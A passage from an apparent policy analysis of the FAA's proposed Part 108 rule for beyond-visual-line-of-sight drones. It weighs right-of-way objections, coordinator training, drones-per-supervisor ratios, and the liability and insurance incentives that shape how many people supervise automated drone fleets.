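The proposal drew more than a million comments. Groups representing pilots of crewed aircraft objected most strongly to the right-of-way rules. Drones currently have to give way to every crewed aircraft. Under Part 108 they would have priority over crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position, except near airports and heliports, in the airspace around busier airports, and over the most densely populated areas.

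If a drone operates without a visual observer, either the drone must detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, or the pilots of those aircraft must spot it. In much of the country, Part 108 would make the pilots responsible.

AOPA (2025), the association of private aircraft owners and pilots, argues that pilots can't reliably spot drones. It cites a 2017 study by Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, which modelled pilots flying at 60 to 160 knots near airports. The chance of seeing a drone was far below 50% in every case, and well under 10% for small hobby drones. A delivery drone is larger and should be easier to see, but a pilot who is also watching for power lines may have little attention to spare.

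Suppose one in ten low-flying aircraft doesn't broadcast, and their pilots see 10% of the drones they meet. If the drones can detect aircraft only by their broadcasts, neither side detects the other in 9% of all encounters. In most of these, the two aircraft would miss each other by chance. But giving the drone priority wouldn't prevent a collision in the rest.

AOPA wants every BVLOS drone to be able to detect aircraft that don't broadcast their position, wherever it flies. It rejects what it calls the "big sky" theory, the belief that there are too few crewed aircraft below 500 feet to worry about. Crop dusters, seaplanes, police helicopters and pipeline inspectors fly there, often far from an airport. AOPA also points out that most drones can stop, hover or change direction more easily than the aircraft that would have to avoid them. It would allow only narrow exceptions, such as for a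 drone hovering beside a structure to inspect it.

The dispute is partly about who should pay. AOPA believes the FAA limited the requirement to spare drone companies the expense, and says they should pay because they are newcomers to the airspace. The expense might be small for a busy delivery service. A $2,000 sensor adds ten cents to each flight if the drone makes 20,000 flights, but $4 if it makes only 500, as a small inspection firm's drone might. A small firm therefore has a better case for an exemption than Amazon does.

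AOPA also criticises how the FAA arrived at the proposal. It says the industry leaders of the 2022 advisory committee all came from the drone business, and the members from crewed aviation refused to endorse the report. This means the report was not a compromise between the two sides, though the complaint about the leadership doesn't show that its recommendations are wrong.

### Five hours or twenty-five

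Airline pilots and other transport workers object to the FAA's proposed standards for coordinators. *FAA Must Prioritize Safety* (2025), a submission from the Transportation Trades Department, a federation of 39 unions, supports the position of the Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA). The FAA would require coordinators to have five hours' experience, all of which they could gain in training. The unions call this too little, because airline and charter pilots need at least 25 hours on flights with paying customers, supervised by a check pilot. The unions also want coordinators to hold a certificate equivalent to a commercial pilot's, and want the FAA to check how well they keep up their skills.

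More hours would help coordinators learn the screens and the local weather but would do little to prepare them for emergencies. A trainee watching 20 drones on ten-minute flights sees 600 flights in five hours and 3,000 in 25. If the automation mishandles ten hazards per million flights, as in the earlier example, the trainee has about a 0.6% chance of seeing one in five hours and a 3% chance in 25. An hour in a simulator with several failures would teach the trainee more about emergencies than 25 hours of watching flights.

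The regular checks proposed by the unions seem more useful than a higher number of hours, because they could reveal coordinators who had lost the habit of reacting. Much of a commercial pilot's training is about landing an aeroplane, and requiring it would make each coordinator more expensive, which would give companies a stronger reason to employ fewer of them.

Some drone companies want to keep people more involved than the FAA does. According to DLA Piper's (2025) summary of the comments, industry groups and many companies objected to the ban on manual control because it would remove human intervention as a backstop. Aloft, which makes software for drone operators, told the FAA that most BVLOS flights are "hybrid operations" in which automation and human control work together. It wants the agency to give credit for visual observers and for pilots who can intervene.

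Aloft says that thousands of waivers have proved such flights safe. The waivers are evidence that companies can fly this way without frequent accidents, but they don't show whether the pilot or the automation prevented accidents. Aloft's argument is more convincing for inspection and police work than for delivery, because a pilot filming a cracked insulator from ten feet away may need finer control than buttons for speed and heading can provide.

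The proposal would also create a practical difficulty for companies that already have waivers. The FAA would stop issuing new BVLOS waivers under Part 107, and the industry groups say there is no clear way to move existing ones to Part 108. A firm whose drones have joysticks might have to buy new aircraft to continue work it has done safely for years. Aerospace America found that companies generally welcomed the proposal, but those already flying worried that its criteria for avoiding other aircraft could create new hurdles.

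### A missed deadline

Congress told the FAA in 2024 to propose a BVLOS rule within four months and to issue the final version within 16 months of the proposal. The proposal came nearly 11 months late. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the agency to finish the rule within 240 days, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2025). That put the deadline around the end of January 2026, but that month the FAA instead reopened the comment period to ask more about right of way and the devices that make crewed aircraft visible to drones.

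On 10 July 2026, the final rule went to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which reviews major regulations. *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it was still there on 8 December, the day after Congress's deadline. AUVSI urged the administration to publish the rule immediately, while AOPA has asked for a revised proposal first. The final text may differ from the proposal on any of the points above, including the coordinator's role.

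Publishing Part 108 won't immediately change staffing. The FAA expects delivery companies to move from Part 135 to Part 108 only once certain prerequisites are complete. For example, manufacturers need accepted designs before anyone can fly under the limits in their instructions. Until companies make the move, their individual waivers or exemptions will continue to determine how many drones each person may supervise. Industry officials quoted in Aviation Week's *BVLOS Rule Will Be Starting Point, Not Finish Line* don't expect the rule alone to bring drones into large-scale commercial use.

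### Australia and Europe

Australia's regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, set the number of drones per pilot company by company. Its permission for one pilot to oversee up to 50 drones applied only to Wing, which designed the drones, wrote the software and trained the pilots. Under Part 108, a limit of 50 drones per pilot in a manufacturer's instructions would apply to anyone who bought the drone and met the other requirements, including a company with worse training or a more difficult site. The Australian approach requires more work from the regulator for each applicant, which may be manageable with a few delivery companies but not with thousands of inspection firms.

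European regulators start from the risk of the flight, which they assess using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The EU applies it to flights that are too risky for its basic rules but don't need airliner-style certification. Britain adopted its own version in 2025, and Australia's regulator also uses SORA for BVLOS flights.

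SORA begins with a score for the danger to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below. Wing's smaller Houston drone would score 6 over a suburb with 2,000 people per square kilometre. Each tenfold change in population density moves the score by one point, so the same drone would score 5 over an area with 200 people per square kilometre. A parachute that reliably softened the impact could lower the score by one or two points.

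The company then grades the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft from "a" to "d". Outside controlled airspace, low flight over a town normally gets a "c". This letter and the ground score together determine an overall level from I to VI. The Wing drone would be at level V without the parachute and level IV if the parachute lowered the ground score by two points.

The overall level determines how much evidence the company needs. SORA lists safety objectives, such as sound procedures, a trained crew, and a control screen suited to its users. At low levels the company may simply declare that it meets an objective. At higher levels it has to supply evidence, and at the most demanding levels an independent body has to check that evidence.

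SORA doesn't specify a number of drones per pilot. A company that wants to fly 20 has to persuade the regulator that one person can manage them with the proposed screen and procedures. This lets a quiet rural service have fewer staff than a city service with the same drones. But SORA's scores describe the risk from a single drone, so 20 drones get the same ground score whether they have 20 pilots or one. The assessment of the screen and procedures therefore has to account for everything that changes when one person is responsible for all of them, and two regulators could reach different numbers for the same application.

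### A number or a test?

A fixed ratio is easier to enforce than a performance standard. If the limit is 20 drones per supervisor, an inspector can compare the flight records with the staff rota without having to judge whether the supervisor was paying enough attention. A company can also plan its staffing and costs without waiting for a regulator's judgement.

But a company can obey the limit on drones per supervisor on paper while giving each drone less attention. If the limit applies to an hourly average, a supervisor could watch 10 drones for 50 minutes and 70 for the other 10, and still average 20. A company could also count a manager who is logged in but answering email, or have its supervisors handle customer complaints between alerts. Inspectors can prevent some of this by applying the limit at every moment and counting only people with no other duties, although a rota alone wouldn't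 prove that someone had no other duties.

More seriously, a fixed ratio limits the number of drones per person, which may be a poor measure of workload. Wing's supervisors were barely busier with 76 drones than with about 30, so limiting each to 20 drones would raise wage costs without an obvious gain in safety. The same limit would be far too high for police pilots watching live video. The right number also changes as the software improves. The FAA has needed more than two years to produce a single BVLOS rule, so a ratio written into federal regulations could be out of date for most of the time it is in force.

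A performance standard would specify what supervisors have to achieve. It might require them to pause launches within one minute of a weather warning at least 95% of the time. A company could then use as few people as it liked, as long as they passed. By the 3/n rule, about 60 tests without a miss would show that the failure rate is below 5%. With one simulated warning per shift, a company with 20 supervisors could run all 60 tests in three days.

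Such a test can fail good supervisors too. A team that misses only 1% of warnings has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 60. A longer test that allowed a few misses would be less likely to fail that team, but it would take more time, and the company would have to repeat it whenever it changed the screen or raised the number of drones.

Companies have more ways to game a performance standard. A company could warn its supervisors before a test, assign its best people to that shift, or run the tests on quiet mornings. It could train supervisors to recognise the simulated warnings without improving their response to real ones. If the standard covered only weather, the company might neglect alerts about missing drones. A regulator could choose the times and hazards itself and keep them secret, but it would need staff who understood each company's system.

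Part 108 would combine the two approaches. The manufacturer's instructions would set a fixed ratio that an inspector could enforce, and the ratio could change with the design without a new federal rule. Its effect on safety would depend on the evidence behind it. The FAA could require manufacturers to test ordinary coordinators, without warning, at the maximum ratio and with several problems at once. If it accepted a calculation of average workload instead, a manufacturer could justify a very high number of drones per coordinator, because drones that fly themselves need almost no attention on an average day.

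Enforcement would also need detailed records. Companies would have to report total flight data to the FAA every month, according to Pilot Institute, but a monthly total can't show how many drones one coordinator had in the air at a given moment. Manufacturers would have to keep flight data for two years and provide it on request. An inspector could compare that data with a minute-by-minute log of who was responsible for each drone, if the company kept one.

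## Do companies and agencies have reason to keep enough supervision?

A company that gives each supervisor more drones keeps all the wages it saves, but other people bear part of the cost when a drone crashes. In November 2026, an Amazon drone near Detroit had just delivered a bottle of shampoo to one household when it crashed onto a neighbour's garage (Kimmins, 2026, *Amazon Drone’s Attempt to Deliver Shampoo Goes Horribly Wrong*). The neighbour had ordered nothing and had no say in how Amazon staffed its flights.

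### How far the incentive can push

A simple model shows how much this might distort a company's choice. Suppose a supervisor earns w dollars an hour and watches N drones, so that supervision costs w/N for each hour a drone flies. Each drone added to the supervisor's load raises the risk of an accident by k per flight hour. Let H now stand for the harm done by an average accident, and s for the share of that harm the company pays. Leaving out costs that don't depend on N, the company's cost per flight hour is:

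w/N + s × k × N × H

The first term falls as N rises and the second grows. The total is lowest when the wages saved by adding one more drone equal the extra harm the company pays for, or w/N² = skH. This gives:

company's cheapest ratio = √(w / (skH))

Society bears all of the harm, whoever pays for it, so for society s is 1:

society's cheapest ratio = √(w / (kH))

A company that pays for a share s of the harm therefore chooses 1/√s times the best number of drones per supervisor. If it pays for a quarter of the harm, it chooses twice as many as it should.

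Suppose an operator earns $30 an hour, each drone added to the operator's load leads to one extra accident per ten million flight hours, and the average accident does $750,000 of harm, because most crashes do little damage but a few could kill. With these invented numbers, the best ratio is 20 drones per operator.

| Share of the harm the company pays | Drones per supervisor it chooses | Wages plus added harm, per flight hour |
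|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20 | $3.00 |
| 50% | 28 | $3.18 |
| 25% | 40 | $3.75 |
| 10% | 63 | $5.22 |
| 1% | 200 | $15.15 |

A company that pays for half the harm it causes creates little overall loss, because near the best ratio of drones to operators, the wages saved almost offset the added risk. The loss grows quickly once the company's share is small. If it pays for 25% of the harm, going from 20 drones per operator to 40 saves the company about 38 cents per flight hour and costs everyone else about $1.13.

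In the model, every added drone adds risk, which may be wrong. Wing's supervisors were barely busier with 76 drones than with 30, so the risk could stay flat up to some number and rise only after that. If it stays flat up to 50 drones and then rises at the model's original rate, the best ratio is 50 drones per supervisor, since every drone up to that point saves wages without adding risk. A company that pays for a quarter of the harm also stops at 50, because the next drone would cost it more in accidents than it saves in wages. Only a company that pays for a much smaller share goes past 50, stopping at 63 if it pays for 10%.

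The incentive to cut supervision does no damage until a company passes the point where risk starts to rise. Nobody knows where that point is, and a company that saves money by operating right at it has a motive to overestimate how far it can safely go. Many companies don't yet have enough orders to reach that point.

### Making the company pay

Liability law can directly raise the share of the harm from its drones that a company pays for. Under strict liability, the company pays however careful it was, while under negligence it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care.

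In theory, either rule can lead a company to the best ratio. If a court knew that 20 drones was the right limit, a company would stay at 20, because it would then owe nothing after an accident, whereas at 40 it would owe all the damages. In practice the court probably knows less about the right number than the company does. The company could also point out that it had obeyed the limit in instructions the FAA had accepted.

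It is even harder to prove that a staff cut caused a particular crash. Suppose a company doubles its drones per supervisor and has 120 crashes over some period instead of 100. A victim usually has to show that the company's carelessness more likely than not caused the harm, but only one crash in six is due to the change. All 120 victims could therefore fail to show this, and the company would pay for none of the 20 extra crashes. The cause is clearer in some cases, such as when a second Amazon drone hit the crane in Arizona seven minutes after the first. A victim could have argued that an attentive supervisor had plenty of time to stop the second drone.

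Strict liability avoids both problems. Harris, in *Drones*, argues for it because a drone has little autonomy and is always under somebody's command. That premise fits an unwatched drone poorly, but such a drone may need strict liability more, since there may be no careless decision during the flight for a court to find. *Liability for Robots* starts from the opposite premise, that robots replace human decisions. It proposes blending the two kinds of rule so that operators and potential victims both take care and manufacturers have a reason to develop safer machines. Manufacturers' incentives matter for drones because Part 108 would let the manufacturer set the limit on drones per person. A manufacturer that had to pay for some of the crashes would be more careful about claiming that one person can supervise 50 drones.

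The law on pilotless drones is unsettled in Europe too. *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Drones and Legal Uncertainties* examines open questions under German and English private law when an autonomous drone falls from the sky and injures people. The article focuses mainly on the concern that this uncertainty holds back developers. The uncertainty could also discourage victims from suing, which would lower *s*.

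Part 108 would make the company, rather than individuals, primarily responsible for safety, according to DLA Piper. The company chooses how many supervisors to employ, so it would bear more of the cost of employing too few, and it has more money than individual employees do. But a pilot under Part 107 has a reason to refuse an unsafe workload, because they could lose their certificate. A flight coordinator under Part 108 wouldn't need a certificate, and might lose their job by refusing.

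The proposed right-of-way rules could weaken victims' claims against the company. If a drone had priority over a helicopter that doesn't broadcast its position, the company could argue after a collision that the helicopter's pilot was at fault. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA) opposes giving drones this priority.

### What insurance can do

Liability gives a firm little reason to supervise its drones if it can't pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a firm has $1 million in assets and insurance combined, and one of its drones crashes and kills somebody. The US Department of Transportation values that harm at more than $13 million, so the firm would pay about a thirteenth of it. If every accident were like this, the ratio of drones to operators that costs the firm least would be 3.6 times the best ratio.

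Compulsory insurance ensures there is at least some money to pay claims. EU rules require it for drones above 20 kilograms, which would include Amazon's MK30, and most member states have their own requirements for lighter drones, according to EASA's *Drone insurance*. In *Liability insurance*, Norway's aviation regulator, Luftfartstilsynet, sets the minimum for aircraft under 500 kilograms at 750,000 special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or about $1 million. A firm with only the minimum would be in roughly the same position as the one in the example. The FAA's fact sheet on Part 108 mentions no insurance requirement.

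Insurance protects victims, but it can weaken a company's motive to be careful. Once the company has paid a fixed premium, another accident costs it much less. In the model, going from 20 drones per supervisor to 40 saves 75 cents in wages per flight hour and adds $1.50 in expected harm. To deter a fully insured company from making this change, the insurer would have to raise the premium by more than 75 cents per flight hour or write a maximum number of drones per supervisor into the policy.

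Either approach requires the insurer to know how the risk depends on the ratio, and insurers have few crashes to learn from. In *Normalizing BVLOS (Beyond Visual Line of Sight)*, Turtola and Haarhuis (2025), underwriters at the aviation insurer Global Aerospace, expect Part 108 to make drone risks easier to assess, claims simpler and, eventually, cover cheaper. They welcome operations manuals, training, limits on working hours and safety management systems, among other things, but don't discuss the number of drones per supervisor. This suggests that the ratio isn't yet central to how insurers think about these flights, though two underwriters can't speak for a whole industry.

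Insurers also want drone companies as customers. In *US push to expand drone operations signals shift for aviation insurance*, Davis says looser drone rules could create a new market for insurers. If one insurer objects to a company's staffing, the company can try another.

### Groundings, neighbours and a famous name

If a crash forces a company to stop flying, the lost business can cost it far more than the damage. Amazon suspended its drone deliveries for about two months in early 2025 to change the drones' software, shortly after the two crashes at its Oregon test range. If a company made a profit of $2 per delivery, a month without flying would cost it $360,000 at 6,000 flights a day and $60 million at a million a day. A very large company could lose more from an accident than everyone else affected by it combined, and might supervise its drones more closely than the model's best ratio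 requires.

The threat of a grounding only works on a company that makes money. Amazon's internal projections suggested that its drone service would lose money on every delivery. For a service like that, a grounding may even save cash, and the main harm to the company is delay. The threat also depends on regulators carrying it out. After the crash near Detroit, the FAA and the NTSB opened investigations, but Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* describes an industry still expanding.

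Neighbours can stop flights too. Amazon put its plans for North Haven, Connecticut, on hold in October 2026, although the town had given planning approval in May, according to Ryan (2026), in *Amazon Pauses Connecticut Drone Delivery Plan*. Lawmakers had raised concerns about noise and wildlife, and the company agreed to meet residents, state lawmakers and a council of mayors before going ahead. Complaints about noise also revived after the Detroit crash, according to IBTimes UK's *'Worse Than Leaf Blowers'* (2026). People can hear a drone but can't tell how many others its supervisor is watching, so local opposition may give Amazon a better reason to buy quieter propellers than to hire supervisors.

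Some state governments have raised safety more directly. In September 2026, 15 states and Harris County, Texas, which includes most of Houston, sued the FAA over its environmental review of expanded drone delivery. They argue that the review did not adequately address potential safety risks (Shepardson, 2026, *US states challenge FAA environmental review of commercial drone package rules*). Michigan was one of the 15 states, and the crash near Detroit happened two months later. But if the suit succeeds, it will probably delay all companies regardless of how careful they are, so it gives each company little reason to be more careful than its competitors.

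A large parent company also has a reputation to protect. *Amazon pauses operations with cargo carrier 21 Air* (Betz, 2026) reported that Amazon suspended operations with the airline after one of its Boeing 767s overran a runway in Miami on 6 September 2026 in a fatal accident. The risk of losing a customer like Amazon should make a contractor careful, and Walmart could put the same pressure on Wing, which delivers for it. No separate retailer can put that pressure on Amazon's own drone operation, because Amazon is both the retailer and the operator. Amazon also suspended 21 Air only after the fatal crash, too late to prevent it.

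### Savings now, accidents later

These pressures are weaker when accidents are rare. A small service with 40 drones in the air for ten hours a day would save about $110,000 a year by dismissing one of its two supervisors. In the model, the change causes one extra accident every three and a half years on average, so the company has a better than even chance of seeing no extra accidents in the first two years. If almost all the harm comes from the one accident in 20 that kills somebody, the change would cause one extra death every 70 years or so on average. The manager who made the cut will have left long before then, and the company may have closed.

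Competition adds to the temptation to cut supervision. By McKinsey's cost figures, a company with 50 busy drones per supervisor can charge 38 cents less per delivery than one with 20. Customers see the price but not the number of drones per supervisor, so they can't reward a company that spends more on supervision. A legal limit on that number for every company would remove this disadvantage.

For now, though, companies seem to compete more over territory than over price. Amazon said its expansion could reach nearly 500 US communities by the end of 2026, according to Ryan. A company in a hurry to expand may do fewer checks for cranes and cables in new delivery areas before it starts cutting supervisors, and missing those hazards could do more harm than having fewer supervisors.

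A company's own motives matter most where nobody else has examined the aircraft. Commercial UAV News quotes the CDA, a drone industry group arguing against the heavier checks in Part 108, as telling the FAA that many recent BVLOS waivers involved "very limited or no assessment" of whether the drone was airworthy. The operating company had to manage most of the risk through its procedures, so a weak incentive to supervise flights carefully would matter under these waivers.

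Poor incident reporting lowers s further, since nobody can sue or ground a company over an event they never hear about. According to the FAA, Part 108 would require companies to report any flight that does more than $500 of damage to property, as well as malfunctions that lead a drone into an unauthorised area. A company can much more easily leave out a near miss with a helicopter, or a launch that the supervisor should have paused, than a drone that came down on a garage roof.

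The reporting duty could even discourage good supervision. Companies would have to report precautionary landings, so a company that wants a clean record might press its supervisors not to order them. Crewed aviation partly addresses this problem by protecting people from some penalties when they report their own mistakes. The FAA could extend similar protection to flight coordinators and judge a company by its crashes and near misses instead of by how often its supervisors step in.

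### Police forces and other public agencies

Public agencies can understaff their flights without any profit motive, as the US Air Force did when it had fewer drone crews per patrol than it considered best. A police department doesn't keep saved wages as profit or risk losing emergency calls to a rival that charges less, but it has a fixed budget. If it assigns twice as many pilots to each drone, it may have to fly half as many hours, and people who call during the hours it no longer flies get no drone.

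The threat of a lawsuit may also affect a police department less than it affects a company. Rapp's *Unmanned Aerial Exposure* examines the civil liability of US police for drones that cause damage on the ground or collide with other aircraft. If the city pays pilots and such claims from different budgets, the department keeps the savings from a staff cut but doesn't pay for the accident. Many states also cap what public bodies owe. A Texas city generally owes at most $250,000 to any one injured person, about 2% of $13 million.

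Politics can make up for some of this. A police chief answers to elected officials, and a drone that killed a bystander might end the programme, while paying one pilot's salary is unlikely to lose anyone an election. But voters know no more about staffing ratios than Amazon's neighbours do, and in Chula Vista they have argued about privacy instead. Most police flights need somebody to watch the video anyway, which is a better protection than politics.

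### Could too much supervision cost lives?

If supervision makes a drone delivery too expensive, the customer may drive to the shop instead and risk a crash. The United States has had about 1.2 road deaths per 100 million miles driven in recent years. The table shows how many drone deliveries it takes to avoid one road death, depending on what each delivery replaces.

| What the drone replaces | Driving avoided | Deliveries per road death avoided |
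|---|---|---|
| A six-mile round trip by car | 6 miles | 14 million |
| One stop on a van's round | perhaps half a mile | 170 million |
| Nothing | none | no deaths avoided |

Virginia Tech's *Measuring the Effects of Drone Delivery in the United States* (2020) studied the possible effects in Christiansburg, Virginia; Austin, Texas; and Columbus, Ohio. It estimated that in a single metropolitan area drones could replace up to 294 million miles of driving a year and prevent up to 580 crashes. At the average US traffic death rate, driving that far would result in three or four deaths. These upper estimates assume that a great many people switch to drones.

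If each delivery saved six miles of driving, it would take 49 million deliveries to save 294 million miles. A rule requiring a pilot for every drone would add about $12 to each delivery, by McKinsey's figures, and would probably end nearly all of them. If all those customers drove instead, the rule would have to prevent three or four drone deaths a year to offset the added road deaths. This is a strong objection to requiring one pilot per drone for ordinary parcels.

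The objection is much weaker against a moderate limit. Limiting each supervisor to 20 drones instead of 50 adds 38 cents per delivery. If that leads 5% of customers to drive instead, it causes one extra road death per 280 million deliveries or so. The added wages are a more serious objection, because they outweigh the benefit unless the limit prevents at least one death per 34 million deliveries.

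All of this assumes that the customer would otherwise have driven, but some drone deliveries replace no car trip. Some of Manna's coffee customers, for example, would presumably have made a cup at home. A person who gets one forgotten ingredient by drone may still drive to the supermarket on Saturday. If half of all deliveries replace no car trip, the road deaths avoided fall by half, while the danger to people under the drones stays the same.

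No one has shown that a drone delivery is safer than a six-mile drive. By the 3/n rule, showing that drones cause less than one death per 14 million deliveries would require about 42 million deliveries without a death, which would take 19 years at 6,000 flights a day.

The case for drones is stronger where they replace helicopters. US civil helicopters have had between 0.5 and 1 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in recent years. At the middle of that range, sparing a two-person crew an hour of flying is worth nearly $200 in deaths avoided, several times the $30 a drone pilot earns in an hour. Switching saves money even if every drone has its own pilot, so requiring supervision leads to more deaths here only if it prevents the switch, as the line-of-sight rule can on a long power line. The same is true of blood deliveries in Rwanda, where a patient could die if a drone stays on the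 ground for lack of a supervisor.
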